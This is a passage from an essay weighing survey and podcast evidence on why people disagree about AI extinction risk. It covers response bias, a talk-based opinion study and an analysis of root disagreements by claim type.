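Another problem is that only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied. This low response rate could have produced the pattern even if knowledge and worry were unrelated. Suppose that, of 1,000 researchers, 200 know the theory and 800 don't, and that half of each group think the risks are overstated. Of those who know the theory, 20% reply, whatever they think. Of those who don't, 10% reply if they think the risks are overstated, because they want to say so, and 5% reply if they don't. The survey then gets 100 replies. Among respondents who know the theory, 50% think the risks are overstated, compared with 67% of those who don't know it. Yet in this invented case, teaching researchers the theory wouldn't change their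 views about the risks.

The survey included a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people were left by that stage, and they read for less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

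The people most worried about AI were slightly less familiar with machine learning itself. A sceptical engineer could say that they worry because they have never had to make one of these systems work. People in industry were the most inclined to think the risks were overstated. This may be because building AI gave them implicit knowledge of its limits, or because they were protecting their salaries.

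77% of the participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% thought that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. Because these figures add up to 119%, at least 19% of participants must have agreed with both statements. Like many members of the public, the people in this group accept that somebody should think about the danger but don't feel much urgency.

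An hour's discussion can change the views of people who are new to the subject. In March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard University heard Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes, and a physics lecturer, Greg Kestin, then put counterarguments and questions to him for another 35. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the risk if companies develop AI largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%.

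| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

*One person who had known nothing at all is not shown.*

The newcomers changed their views the most and gained the most confidence. This fits the idea that some people are unworried only because they haven't heard the arguments for worrying. It fits Scott Alexander's warning equally well, since people who know little about a subject are the easiest to convince of anything, true or false. Some may also have given the answer that seemed polite after listening to a speaker for an hour, although the survey was anonymous. Nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted.

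Ten experts are too few to show much. Only two changed their estimates, and both lowered them. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who knew a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten did so.

The bigger problem with using the study to learn why people oppose the priority is that almost no opponents attended. Before the talk began, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so only about six of the 89 did not. The study mostly measured supporters becoming more worried. An event for 89 people who had said they disagreed would be far more useful, and better still if someone other than the speaker ran the survey.

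Nobody in these two studies was both well informed and strongly sceptical, as the 2023 collaborators were. An advocate might change many minds by explaining the argument to people new to the subject, but repeating it to well-informed sceptics would probably achieve very little.

### Facts, forecasts and values

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what people on opposite sides say publicly about AI, using 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose host interviews scientists and technology executives at length. They used several language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI and the claims supporting them, and two people checked a sample of the results.

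The guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. Where the two conflicted, they looked for the claims that the disagreement started from. They didn't count a disagreement as a starting point if settling another one would resolve it.

| Kind of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share of all claims in the arguments |
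|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

*Most of the remainder concerns definitions.*

About two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes or forecasts. One example is the disagreement between Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can ever guarantee control over a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether good AI systems could repair the damage done by bad ones.

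Rosenberg and colleagues found something similar among people who had two months to explain themselves, which supports taking the stated reasons seriously. If the guests really disagree about whether a failure would be recoverable, evidence about failures should matter to both of them.

The podcast also provides limited evidence against the idea that worried people rely on longer arguments. Pessimistic conclusions had an average of 5.85 supporting claims, only slightly more than the 5.47 for optimistic ones. Having more claims weakens a conclusion if they must all hold, but can strengthen it if they are separate reasons.

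The percentages look more precise than they are. The thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so one talkative guest can appear in many of them. Speakers also left over 40% of their value judgements unstated, and the language models had to infer these from the rest of what was said. If a model missed some, values would seem to matter less than they do.

Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why the speakers argue as they do, and they note that what people say in public may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinion. A motive would be hard to see in data like these. Someone who wants to go on building AI is unlikely to say that extinction wouldn't be so bad, and much more likely to say that a failure would be recoverable, which the researchers would count as a disagreement about causes. An AI executive trying to impress investors might well say the same thing.

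The figure for values may also be low because the guests were discussing whether AI threatens humanity, and few people want humanity to go extinct. Ruth and Paul, however, have to decide whether to take money from malaria patients to protect people who may never be born. They could agree about every cause and forecast and still vote differently, because the board's decision depends on how much those future people count.
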